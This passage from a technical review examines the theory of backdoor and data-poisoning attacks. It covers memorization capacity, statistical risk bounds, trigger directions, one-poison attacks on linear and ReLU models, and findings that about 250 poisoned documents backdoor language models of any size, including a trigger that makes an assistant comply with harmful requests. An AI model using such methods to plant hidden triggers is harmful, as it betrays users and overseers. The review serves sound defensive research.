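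Manoj and Blum's proof also rules out backdoors on the body's outer surface, where one might seem possible because the surface has zero volume. They suppose that some classifier ĥ agrees with h* on clean data but gives the label −1 to a point p on the surface that h* labels +1. Because ĥ is right with probability 1, it is right on every interior point of the positive side. On a segment from p to an interior point of the negative side, ĥ labels both ends −1. A straight line can cross the boundary of a half-space only once, so ĥ must label the whole segment −1. But just past p, the segment is in the interior of the positive side, where ĥ outputs +1, which is a contradiction.

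The argument fails if p lies on the true decision boundary, because the segment may then enter the negative side at once. Manoj and Blum therefore remove all points on that boundary from the input space. Without this step, the result itself can fail. In the disc, for example, suppose h* labels the dividing line +1 and a trigger sends every positive input to one point on that line, away from the centre. A single poisoned example then always succeeds by turning the line slightly, as it did against threshold classifiers by moving the threshold.

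With the dividing line removed, zero capacity does rule out a backdoor. Every triggered positive input then lies at a positive distance from the true boundary. As the clean sample grows, any classifier that fits it converges to h* and eventually labels each of these inputs correctly. The attack success rate therefore falls to zero, so no sequence of these classifiers can approach a backdoored one.

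The result also depends on clean data coming arbitrarily close to the boundary. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and clean inputs stay at least 0.1 away from the dividing line, but the input space still includes the strip around the line. The weights (1, −0.1) then label every clean input correctly, but they give the point (0.01, 0.5) a score of 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, whereas h* labels it +1. A trigger that moves every positive input to this point therefore makes the classifier label them all −1. A wide margin usually makes a task easier to learn, but here it also leaves room for a backdoor.

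### Functions with spare sign changes

Clean data can cover the entire input space and still leave room for a backdoor if the hypothesis class is flexible enough. In Example 13, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier may switch between +1 and −1 a limited number of times as the input increases. The true labeler needs s switches, but s is unknown, and the learner uses the class that allows up to d. The capacity is then at least ⌊(d − s)/2⌋, half the number of spare switches, rounded down.

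One example is a spam filter that looks only at the share of capital letters in an email. The true rule flags any email with a share of at least 0.5, so it switches once (s = 1), and the learner allows three switches. The attacker's trigger changes the capitals in a spam email until their share is exactly 0.7, and doesn't change legitimate email. A classifier can use its three switches to flag every share from 0.5 upwards except 0.7, switching at 0.5, on reaching 0.7 and on leaving it. If the share has a continuous distribution, it equals 0.7 with probability zero, so this classifier makes no errors on ordinary email.

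Each further exception adds at most two switches, which is why the bound divides by two. With s = 1 and d = 21, the attacker can set the labels of ten separate points. Manoj and Blum print the condition as s ≤ d + 2, but the bound guarantees an attack only when d ≥ s + 2.

ERM may widen the exception as far as the nearest clean examples, but the extra error shrinks as the clean sample grows, as it does with threshold classifiers.

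An attacker can still plant a backdoor when the number of switches is exactly right. With d = s = 1, the class contains both ordinary and strict thresholds, which differ at a single point, and the attacker can again use that point. The example is idealized because it relies on values that have probability zero. In practice, the share of capitals in an email is a fraction such as 7/10. Some ordinary emails will have that share, and clean examples with it would contradict the poisoned ones.

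### Why the number of parameters is not enough

You can't tell from the number of parameters whether a model has room for a backdoor. Every linear classifier in three dimensions has three weights, but the capacity is at least 2 when clean data lie on the flat sheet. It is zero when the data fill a ball around the origin and the input space leaves out the true boundary. The capacity would still be zero if the ball had a million dimensions and the classifier had a million weights.

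Capacity depends on the permitted triggers as well as the data. Suppose x₂ in the flat-sheet example is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the attacker can only shift inputs by 0.5 along the second axis. Three quarters of the shifted positive inputs then land where ordinary positive inputs already occur. No classifier can label all the shifted inputs −1 and stay accurate on clean data, so the capacity is zero, even though the data and the hypothesis class are unchanged.

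Changing the class can remove one backdoor but leave another. If the learner deletes x₃ before training, a shift along the third axis no longer affects the output, so the original trigger stops working. The shift of 5 along the second axis still works, because the classifier only has to handle values of x₂ between −1 and 1 but also assigns labels far outside that range. Deleting x₂ as well would stop this second trigger without reducing accuracy, since the true label depends only on x₁.

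## What happens when clean data leave no empty region for a trigger?

Memorization capacity excludes any region that clean data can reach, even one they reach only once in a trillion draws. It can therefore be zero even when an attack would work almost perfectly.

A small change to the flat-sheet example can reduce the capacity to zero while leaving the backdoor practical. Clean inputs there had x₃ = 0, and a shift of 0.5 along the third axis was a working trigger. Suppose instead that x₃ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, independently of x₁ and x₂. If the attacker can shift inputs only along this axis, the capacity is zero, because clean inputs have a tiny but positive chance of landing where shifted inputs do. But the weights (1, 0, −5) still carry the backdoor. They mislabel a clean input only if x₃ is at least 20 standard deviations from its mean.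 They fail on a shifted positive input only if x₃ started at least 10 standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability under 10⁻²³. The attack would fail only if the clean sample were far larger than anyone could collect.

The objection is stronger for neural networks. A network computes a score that varies continuously with the input, and the sign of the score gives the label. Suppose that h* is such a network and that clean data have positive density everywhere. If another network labels one triggered input differently from h*, then because both scores are continuous, the two networks also disagree in a small region around that input, where clean data sometimes fall. Leaving aside inputs with a score of exactly zero, the capacity is therefore zero for networks of any size.

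Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* that earlier theories, including Manoj and Blum's, do not measure how well a given attack works. The paper derives bounds on the errors of a poisoned model.

### Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one

In Wang and colleagues' model, the labels are 0 and 1, and the learner estimates f*(x), the probability that an input x has the label 1. Labels may be noisy, so even the best classifier may make mistakes. The attacker chooses a fixed vector η as the trigger. With probability ρ, the attacker shifts each training example by η and relabels it 0, whatever its true class, so about a fraction ρ of the training data is poisoned.

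The bounds concern a model's risk, the average gap between its estimates and the target values. The target is the correct estimate, f*(x), on clean inputs and the attacker's chosen value, 0, on triggered inputs. An attack succeeds if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's clean risk and triggered risk both stay within a constant multiple of a cleanly trained model's risk on clean inputs.

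*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* criticizes this definition because the constant can be very large. With a constant of 100, for example, a clean model's risk of 1 per cent would allow a triggered risk of 100 per cent. The definition is strict only when the clean risk is small. If the clean risk is 0.01 per cent, the same constant limits the triggered risk to 1 per cent.

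Bayes' rule explains what determines the two risks. Write ν(x) for the density of clean inputs at x. With unlimited poisoned data, the best estimate a learner could make is

(1 − ρ) · ν(x) · f*(x) / [ (1 − ρ) · ν(x) + ρ · ν(x − η) ].

The denominator sums the contributions of clean inputs at x and inputs that the trigger moved there from x − η. The estimate is close to f*(x) where clean inputs dominate and close to 0 where triggered inputs dominate. The attacker wants both results, so the attack works less well only where clean and triggered inputs overlap.

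Wang and colleagues turn this into upper bounds:

clean risk ≤ R/(1 − ρ) + C · (h/(1 − ρ))^α

triggered risk ≤ R/ρ + C · (h/ρ)^α

Here R is the poisoned model's risk on the mixture it was trained on, and it usually shrinks as the training set grows. The overlap term h is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction, for the class where this probability is larger. It does not shrink with more data. C and α depend on how the learner measures error, and both equal 1 for absolute error. At a poison fraction of 1 per cent, the first bound multiplies R by about 1.01 and the second by 100, so the guarantee for triggered inputs is much weaker.

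The bounds give the right answer for the noisy sheet, where the capacity did not. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly within each class. A quarter of the trigger's length is 0.125, or 12.5 standard deviations, so h is below 10⁻³⁴. Almost all the error the bounds allow then comes from R, the ordinary difficulty of learning from a finite sample.

The upper bounds require that the density of each class not rise with distance from the class mean. They also exclude triggers that might move inputs of class 0 onto class 1. A trigger that points straight from one mean to the other must be at least four times as long as the distance between the two means.

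The lower bounds cover the opposite case, in which the trigger moves many inputs of class 1 onto the center of that class. The training data then contain conflicting labels there, which collecting more data does not resolve, and both risks therefore stay above zero. These bounds include unspecified constants, so they describe how the risks scale but do not predict an attack success rate.

### Why the direction of least variance works best

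The overlap term depends on how far clean data spread in the trigger's direction. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, Wang and colleagues work this out for classes that follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. They find that the most effective trigger of a given length points in the direction in which clean data vary least. Flynn and colleagues found the same for linear models.

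If the trigger has length s and clean data have variance σ² in its direction, h shrinks roughly like exp(−s²/(32σ²)). A smaller variance therefore has the same effect as a longer trigger. Suppose that a clean model's risk falls as n^(−γ), where n is the size of the training set. For absolute error, the overlap term keeps pace if

s ≥ σ · √(32γ · log n).

Wang and colleagues prove that the required length does grow like √(log n), though the constant may be smaller. Going from a thousand training examples to a million doubles log n, so the trigger must be about 41 per cent longer.

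A trigger of fixed length must therefore eventually fail to meet their definition, but the backdoor may remain just as useful to the attacker. Suppose overlap always keeps 0.001 per cent of triggered inputs from being misclassified. Once the clean model's risk is far below 0.001 per cent, the attack counts as unsuccessful, even though it still works on 99.999 per cent of triggered inputs.

When clean data do not vary at all in some direction, the theory recovers the empty-direction result that any trigger along that direction succeeds, however short it is. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why triggers too faint for people to see can work on images, which often have many nearly redundant dimensions.

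The result is asymptotic, however, and learning a short trigger may take a lot of data. The model's estimate has to drop from as much as 1 to 0 over the length of the trigger. A learner that averages over neighboring examples cannot make this drop until it has neighbors closer than that length. The theorem assumes that the poisoned problem has the same rate of learning as the clean one, but the constant in front of the rate can grow as the trigger shrinks. The rate can also be slow. For the smooth functions in Wang and colleagues' example, squared error falls as n^(−2/(p + 2)) with p features, so with ten features a learner needs 64 times as much data to halve this error.

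An experiment tests the theory on two normal distributions in the plane, with means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and variances of 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. Each training set has 100 examples, about 20 per cent of them poisoned. The triggers have lengths of 1, 3 and 5 and point in five directions. Over 20 repetitions, longer triggers gave lower errors on both clean and triggered inputs, and vertical triggers gave the lowest error on triggered inputs. But the vertical direction both has low variance and is perpendicular to the line between the class means, so the experiment does not show whether the low variance or the distance from the other class reduced the error.

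Tests on real images used a square patch of varying brightness in the lower-right corner. The backdoor worked better as the patch's pixel value rose from 1 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, reaching 99 per cent accuracy on triggered images in both MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The MNIST test provides little evidence about crowded data, since the corners of those images are almost always blank.

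The theory extends to models that generate data. Wang and colleagues trained an image generator on MNIST with an extra class, "10", whose images were sevens with a square patch. The generator learned to produce patched sevens for the new class and ordinary digits for the others. The trigger is the class label "10", which no clean example uses, so this experiment again tests an empty region.

### Distance between clean and poisoned data

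In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) state the idea of separation more generally. They hypothesize that, in an effective attack, adding the poisoned data hardly changes the model's predictions on the original data, provided the two sets are far apart. They derive this hypothesis from kernel-based learners and propose that it also holds for deep networks.

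Kernel smoothing, one such learner, estimates an input's label as a weighted average of the training labels that gives nearby examples more weight. Suppose that an example at distance D has weight exp(−D²/2), and that the training set has 100 clean examples with label 1 and 10 poisoned ones with label 0. A clean test input is at distance 1 from every clean example and distance 2 from every poisoned one, while a triggered input is at distance 2 from every clean example and distance 1 from every poisoned one. The estimates are 0.98 for the clean input and 0.69 for the triggered one. Both are above 1/2, so the learner labels both inputs 1 and the backdoor fails.

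If the larger distance is 5 instead of 2, the estimate for the clean input rises above 0.99999 and the estimate for the triggered input falls to about 0.00006. The backdoor now works with almost no effect on clean predictions. It would work even with one poisoned example instead of ten, because the clean examples are too far away to outweigh it.

Xian and colleagues prove a precise version of this trade-off for kernel smoothing on normally distributed clean data. According to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, their theorem shows that as the training set grows, a strong enough trigger can make up for a small poison fraction, with no harm to the clean task and no error on triggered inputs. Xian and colleagues also tested recent attacks on deep networks with standard image datasets, and report that the results support the hypothesis.

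It is hard to say what "far apart" means for deep networks. A one-pixel trigger can work even though the total change in pixel values is small. The relevant distance may depend on how much that pixel normally varies, or it may be the distance between the network's internal representations of the images. Wang and colleagues allow for the second possibility by letting their inputs be the output of a network's feature-extracting layers. But training on poisoned data can change those layers, so the attack may partly determine the distance.

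### What a convolutional network learns first

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, study how a two-layer network learns by gradient descent when only its first layer is trained.

Each input in their model consists of P patches, like an image cut into squares, and each patch is a vector with d coordinates. One patch contains a useful feature, drawn at random from K perpendicular vectors of length 1. Its sign gives the label, +1 or −1. The other patches contain random noise. The attacker takes examples from the non-target class, replaces one noise patch in each with a trigger vector v, and changes the label. The trigger is perpendicular to all K features.

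The noise extends in every direction, including the trigger's, but it is spread over d dimensions, so the trigger's direction is nearly empty. If the main noise vector has a typical length of σ, its standard deviation in any one direction is only σ/√d.

Li and Liu describe training as a race between the features and the trigger. Each feature appears in about n/K of the n training examples, while the trigger appears in all the poisoned ones. The network's response to a weak signal is cubic, so a filter that already responds slightly to a pattern learns it at an accelerating pace. In their simplified calculation, learning a feature takes time proportional to K, and learning the trigger takes time proportional to

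n / (n_poison · ‖v‖³),

where n_poison is the poison count and ‖v‖ is the trigger's length. More features therefore help the attacker, because each one appears in fewer examples.

Every poisoned example contains a feature that indicates its true class and a trigger that indicates the target class. After learning both, the network must also respond more strongly to the trigger than to the feature in order to fit the attacker's label. Li and Liu prove that the response to the trigger remains stronger through the later stages of training.

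The main theorem requires the poison fraction to be much larger than 1/(K · ‖v‖²). With K = 100 features, this threshold is 1 per cent for a trigger v of length 1 and 0.04 per cent for one of length 5. Well above this threshold, and under further conditions on the noise, the dimension d and the size of the training set, both the clean accuracy and the attack success rate approach 100 per cent as d grows. A companion theorem shows that the same network trained on clean data almost always ignores the trigger.

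Li and Liu then varied the poison fraction on MNIST from 1 to 10 per cent in steps of one percentage point. The table gives the lowest fraction that produced an attack success rate above 95 per cent. The poison counts are calculated from these fractions.

| Training examples | Lowest successful fraction | Attack success rate | Poison count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | none up to 10% | 69.0% at 10% | 200 at 10% |
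| 4,000 | 4% | 96.3% | 160 |
| 6,000 | 3% | 95.5% | 180 |
| 8,000 | 2% | 98.9% | 160 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 99.3% | 200 |

Clean accuracy stayed above 99 per cent throughout. Li and Liu take the falling fraction as support for their condition on the poison count. But if the number of features and the trigger's length stay the same, their threshold is a constant fraction, so the attacker should need more poison as the training set grows. From 4,000 examples upwards, the required count looks roughly constant instead. The smallest training set doesn't fit this pattern, since 200 poisoned examples were not enough there.

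Another experiment supports the idea of a race more directly. On CIFAR-10 with 5 per cent of the training images poisoned, loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first five passes through the data.

### Does capacity predict which trained models are vulnerable?

The idea of excess capacity suggests that more flexible models should be easier to backdoor. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) study backdoors as incremental learning, in which a model gradually takes in the poisoned examples. They also use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a prediction. They find that more flexible classifiers learn a backdoor more easily and without becoming much more complex.

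This agrees with the general idea, but flexibility in practice also depends on regularization, which penalizes large weights. Memorization capacity doesn't reflect these penalties. Dividing every weight of a linear classifier by ten leaves its labels unchanged, so limiting the size of the weights removes no classifier from H and cannot change the capacity.

The limit matters when the learner also wants a clear margin, for example a score of at least 1 for spam and at most −1 for other email. To make a spam email pass as non-spam, the trigger must then change the score by at least 2. A trigger of length s can change the score by at most s times the length of the weight vector, so the vector's length must be at least 2/s. Manoj and Blum use this relation in their Theorem 6. Two learners with the same H, and so the same capacity, can therefore differ in which triggers they will learn if one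 limits its weights more tightly.

Some evidence also goes against the view that a backdoor is simply overfitting. *Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) reports that a poisoned network's decision function becomes smoother around triggered inputs. Memorizing the poisoned examples one by one would naturally make the function more irregular, so the result fits better with a network that has learned one simple rule about the trigger.

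### Why VC arguments do not carry over to neural networks

Manoj and Blum's theorem may not predict that an attack will work, even if a network has positive memorization capacity. The theorem's proof relies on the VC dimension to extend the result from the poisoned examples to new triggered inputs, and Manoj and Blum acknowledge that such arguments do not explain how well neural networks handle new inputs.

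In Li and Liu's experiment with 4,000 training images, 160 poisoned examples were enough for the attack, far fewer than the standard formula requires. A network that can fit every possible labeling of those images has a VC dimension of at least 4,000. With a hidden constant of one, the formula then requires at least 80,000 poisoned examples to guarantee an attack success rate of 95 per cent, which is twenty times the size of the whole training set.

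The formula requires so many examples because its guarantee must hold for every classifier that fits the data. A very flexible class also contains a classifier that memorizes the 160 poisoned images individually and labels all other triggered images correctly. It makes no training errors, so ERM could return it and the attack would fail, but gradient descent evidently found a different classifier.

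The part of the proof that shows a backdoored classifier exists does not use the VC dimension, so it also applies to networks. But whether training produces that classifier rather than one of the many others that fit the data depends on the training method. Li and Liu answer this question for one two-layer network and one model of the data.

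## How many poisoned examples does an attack need?

Theorem 9 also gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack. Up to a constant factor, Manoj and Blum put it at

m = (VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε_adv.

A spam filter that gives weights to 100 words has a VC dimension of 101. For an attack success rate of 95 per cent (ε_adv = 0.05) and a 5 per cent chance of failure (δ = 0.05), the formula gives (101 + 3)/0.05, or about 2,080 poisoned emails. The general guarantee for ERM has an extra logarithm, which raises this to about 6,100.

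The formula does not include the size of the clean training set, so the guarantee is the same whether the 2,080 poisoned emails make up about 2 per cent of a training set of 100,000 or about 0.02 per cent of a training set of ten million. Manoj and Blum point out that the poison fraction can therefore be vanishingly small, as long as there are enough poisoned examples.

The poisoned fraction matters for a learner that tolerates some training errors, because it equals the training error of the true labeler h*. If the learner accepts any classifier with a training error below 0.1 per cent and rejects the rest, it must reject h* when 2 per cent of the training examples are poisoned but may return h* when 0.02 per cent are.

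The formula gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, but some attacks need far fewer. In the flat-sheet example, suppose x₁ is spread evenly between 1 and 2 for positive inputs, and the learner keeps the second weight at zero. A poisoned example with x₁ = 1.3 forces the third weight low enough to flip every shifted input with x₁ up to 1.3, but perhaps no others. The attack success rate is therefore at least the share of positive inputs whose x₁ is below the largest poisoned x₁. With 59 random poisoned examples, this share has a 95 per cent chance of being at least 95 per cent, whereas the formula gives about 120 examples. An attacker who could choose the poisoned input would need only one, with x₁ = 2.

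### Near-constant counts in language models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack on a large language model depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their fraction of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a run of random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

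The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 as success, and the models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents showed rises of more than 200. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If the largest model had needed the same fraction as the smallest, the attack would have required about 5,400 documents.

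Training the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text made little difference either. This check changed only the amount of clean text and kept model size fixed. That matters because larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden any dilution by their extra clean text.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family and continued its training with poison fractions between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when they were packed densely into batches, the groups of examples that a model processes in one update. The researchers suggest that the attack needs a certain number of successive updates on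 poisoned data, but they leave this for further study.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In these runs, the training data always contained as many harmful requests paired with refusals as poisoned examples, and only the amount of harmless data varied separately. The result shows that unrelated data barely dilute the backdoor, but the runs did not test what happens when refusals greatly outnumber poisoned examples.

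These experiments agree with Theorem 9 that adding more ordinary text need not weaken the attack. Text that does not contain the trigger cannot contradict what the model learns about the trigger from the poisoned documents. But the theorem's formula also grows with the VC dimension, which for neural networks generally rises with the number of parameters. Taken as a prediction, the formula implies that the largest model needs at least 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest, but the experiments found no such increase.

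Clean data can never remove the backdoor in Theorem 9, but a language model is trained on its data in sequence and can gradually stop fitting examples that no longer appear. When Souly and colleagues continued training the Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even among models whose success rates had started near 100 per cent.

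### Can a single example be enough?

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann and colleagues prove that one poisoned example can backdoor a linear model even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. Earlier proofs for a single example assumed that the attacker knew the data or their exact distribution. Here the attacker knows only the number n of training examples, an upper limit R on their length as vectors, the learning algorithm and its settings, and the range of the model's scores, from −B to B. For regression, where the aim is to produce an exact number, the attacker must also be able to query the finished model.

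Unlike Manoj and Blum's attacker, this attacker can use an artificial point x_p in a random direction as the poisoned example, instead of a real input with a trigger added to it. The trigger then adds a multiple of x_p to an input.

For classification, the learner minimizes half the squared length of the weight vector plus C times the total hinge loss. The hinge loss of an example is zero if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and otherwise equals the amount by which the score falls short of that margin. The constant C sets how much the hinge loss counts relative to the penalty on large weights.

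The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the trained model gives x_p a score below 1, although its label is +1. Moving the weights slightly in the direction of x_p then reduces the loss on x_p at a rate of C·r², where r is the length of x_p. Two effects oppose this. The penalty on the weights rises at a rate below 1, and each clean example can add at most C·τ·R·r, where τ is an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between x_p and any clean example, ignoring its sign. If

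C·r² > 1 + C·n·τ·R·r,

the move reduces the total loss, so the model was not at the minimum after all. The trained model must therefore give x_p a score of at least 1. Adding B·x_p to an input then raises its score by at least B, which lifts even the lowest possible clean score, −B, to zero.

The attacker does not need to know the clean data, because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to every clean input. This keeps τ, the bound on the cosines, small. But the small overlaps can add up across the n clean examples, so the length of the poisoned input x_p has to grow with the training set. For large n, the condition is roughly r > n·τ·R, where r is the length of x_p and R is the length of the longest clean input. With 1,000 clean examples of 784 coordinates each, as in MNIST, all the cosines stay below about 0.145 with 95 per cent probability, and x_p must be about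 145 times as long as the longest clean input. With 100,000 clean examples, the factor is about 18,000.

These lengths assume that every clean example pulls against the poisoned one as hard as possible. In practice, clean examples with zero hinge loss do not pull, and the others partly cancel each other out, so a shorter poisoned example can work.

If clean data are always zero along the chosen direction, as they are along the third axis of the flat sheet, τ is zero. Any length above 1/√C is then enough, however large the training set is. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that, in this case, the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same answers on clean inputs as a model trained without x_p. This is because the learner effectively fits two separate sets of weights, and clean inputs use only one of them.

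For other directions, the model's risk on clean data is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times its risk on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. With n = 1,000 examples, that factor is about 1.001. The bound is useful only if the model does well on the mixture, and a linear model that has to fit one enormous example might not.

The result extends to ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero at each layer. The proof assumes that the layers are very wide and have no bias terms (added constants), and that their weights stay close to their random starting values. The attacker must also know how fast the network's output can change near x_p. The first layer maps two perpendicular inputs to vectors with a cosine of about 0.32, so clean examples interfere with the poisoned one even if they start out perpendicular to it. The required length again grows with n.

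The trigger works because the model has no bias terms, so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The model therefore gives x + αx_p the same label as x_p + x/α. Since x/α is tiny when α is large, that label is the attacker's.

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on five classification datasets: Spambase (spam), Phishing (fraudulent websites), Covertype (forest types), MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also tested it on two regression datasets, Parkinsons and Abalone. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to about 50,000 examples. In the classification tests, one poisoned example was enough to give every triggered test input the target label, and accuracy on clean inputs fell only modestly, if at all. On Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one, though the trigger on CIFAR-10 was about four times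 that length.

This is consistent with the figure of 2,080, since Manoj and Blum do not prove that fewer examples would fail. Their count covers every class with the given VC dimension, every ERM learner and poisoned inputs drawn at random, whereas Peinemann and colleagues consider one training method and an example designed for it.

They also put weaker conditions on the trigger. Manoj and Blum require that it leave the true label unchanged, but a very long shift in a random direction will often carry an input across the true boundary, in which case the model is right to change its answer.

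Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a defender could detect the poisoned example. A simple check for unusually long inputs would find an example as long as the theorem requires for a random direction. The shorter examples in some of the experiments would pass that check, but other checks might catch them.

### Exchanging poison for trigger strength

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much stronger a trigger must be when the attacker can poison less of the data. The clean data consist of two equally large, normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. The attacker takes a fraction π of the positive class, shifts it by a distance α in a fixed direction and relabels it as negative, so π is twice the poisoned fraction of the whole training set. The main results concern triggers whose direction carries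 no information about the true class.

The learner has unlimited data and minimizes squared error. Its model is a quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

which adds to a linear score the square of one feature, the input's component along a direction u. Seddik and Seddik compare two cases. Without feature learning, β is zero and the model is linear. With feature learning, u is the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger.

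The linear model learns a weight proportional to πα along the trigger's direction. Adding the trigger moves an input by α in that direction, so its score changes in proportion to πα². To keep the same effect with less poison, the attacker has to raise α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

With feature learning, training gives the squared feature a coefficient β proportional to πα². The squared feature of a triggered input is also proportional to α², so the trigger changes the score in proportion to πα⁴. The required trigger strength therefore scales as π^(−1/4). If the attacker cuts π by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger against the linear model but only about 3.2 times stronger against the model with feature learning.

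Suppose clean accuracy is 93 per cent and the attacker wants a 90 per cent success rate. If π is 1 per cent, the limiting formulas for small π require a trigger of about 25 standard deviations without feature learning and 6 with it. If π is 0.01 per cent, they require about 250 and 19. These are standard deviations of the clean data in the trigger's direction, so a trigger of a given length is more effective where the data vary less, as Wang and colleagues found. Seddik and Seddik state the opposite, but their formula contains the inverse of the covariance, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding.

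Feature learning makes a successful attack cheaper but does not raise the highest attainable success rate. For small π, both models have the same ceiling,

Φ(S + 1/S),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ(S) is the clean accuracy. Squared error also penalizes scores that are too negative, so even an extremely strong trigger only brings the average score of triggered inputs to −1. Individual scores scatter around this average, and a few remain positive. At 93 per cent clean accuracy, the ceiling is about 98.5 per cent. It can never fall below 97.7 per cent, because S + 1/S is always at least 2.

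Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², so a defender who monitors it gets little warning. However, the calculation fixes the direction u in advance and does not prove that training finds it. Seddik and Seddik checked this in one setting by training u along with the other parameters. The alignment of u with the trigger reached 95 per cent of the maximum for a moderate trigger and 64 per cent for a trigger four times as strong.

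They then tested the scaling using pairs of classes from three image datasets: threes and eights from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They drew 10,000 artificial training points from normal distributions with the same means and covariance as the images. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 with feature learning and −1/2 without it. This supports the formulas for finite samples and realistic covariances, but the training points were not actual images.

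The success rates are harder to interpret. On MNIST, with π at 1 per cent and α = 1, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time with feature learning and 15 per cent without it. But clean accuracy was also higher with feature learning, at 97 per cent compared with 85 per cent, whereas the theory predicts nearly equal values. The two models must therefore differ in something besides the trigger detector. In a further comparison on all the datasets, the attack needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction when the neural network could learn its features than when its features were frozen.

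Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a possible mechanism for the near-constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues observed, but it explains only part of the pattern. If the poison count stays fixed while the training set grows 20-fold, the poison fraction π falls 20-fold, and the trigger must still become about 2.1 times stronger with feature learning. The attacks on the language models needed no such increase. Their trigger phrase may be closer to an empty direction, where the formulas imply that a trigger of any strength works at any poison fraction.

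### Attacks on one ordinary input

The poison fraction does matter when the attacker targets an ordinary input. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who wants the model to misclassify one test input, such as a single loan application. Only the attacker knows which input is the target, and they may replace up to a fraction η of the training examples with anything. The learner's error is the probability that the attacker can force a mistake on an input drawn at random from D.

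When h* belongs to H, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order VC(H)·η. For the 100-word spam filter, replacing 2,080 of ten million emails gives 101 × 0.000208, or about 2.1 per cent, up to a constant. If the attacker replaces 2,080 of 100,000, the product is above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Collecting a hundred times as much data therefore makes a large difference here, but it has no effect on the backdoor in Theorem 9.

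The difference lies in where the test input comes from. Hanneke and colleagues draw it from D, so clean training examples carry information about its label, and a larger clean sample carries more. Marked spam comes from an irrelevant set, and clean examples carry no information about that set.

A simple case shows why no learner can beat this rate. Suppose there are 100 rare kinds of email, each with a probability just under η, and that H can label each kind independently. If the target belongs to one of these kinds, the attacker can usually replace every training example of that kind with a common email. The learner then has to guess and is wrong half the time. The rare kinds together make up almost 100η of all email, so the error is about 50η.

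A learner can reach the rate by using a majority vote. Suppose the attacker can replace k examples, a fraction η of the training set. The learner splits the training set into 3k equal groups, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. The replaced examples can affect at most k groups, so the attack succeeds only if at least k/2 other classifiers would have been wrong about the target without tampering. The share of inputs for which this happens is at most six times the average error of one classifier trained on clean data. Each group has 1/(3η) examples, so with a good learning algorithm that average error is of order VC(H)·η.

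The same vote would also keep k backdoor examples out of most groups, so the attacker could no longer rely on Theorem 9, which assumes a single ERM classifier. But the vote would not guarantee correct answers on marked spam, because classifiers trained on clean email can still disagree with h* there.

A majority vote over classifiers in H might not belong to H. Hanneke and colleagues show that for half-spaces in d dimensions, a learner can return a single half-space and keep the error at order d³·η. With d = 100, this guarantee is much weaker than the one for the vote.

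All these rates assume that some classifier in H is perfect. If the best one has error OPT, Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times OPT plus a term of order VC(H)·η. The constant cannot be 1, because for every deterministic learner there is a problem in which the attacker can raise the learner's error to at least twice OPT. A randomized learner can avoid this limit. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that the best randomized learner's error exceeds OPT by an amount of order √(VC(H)·η). For the spam filter with 2,080 replaced emails out of ten million, this excess is about 14 percentage points, up to a constant, compared with about 2 when a perfect filter exists.

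## When can a defender who knows the possible triggers detect the poisoning?

A learner who uses the list of permitted patches, which plain ERM ignores, can often either detect the poisoning or learn a classifier that the trigger does not affect. The simplest case is a linear classifier and a short trigger.

### A trigger no longer than the margin

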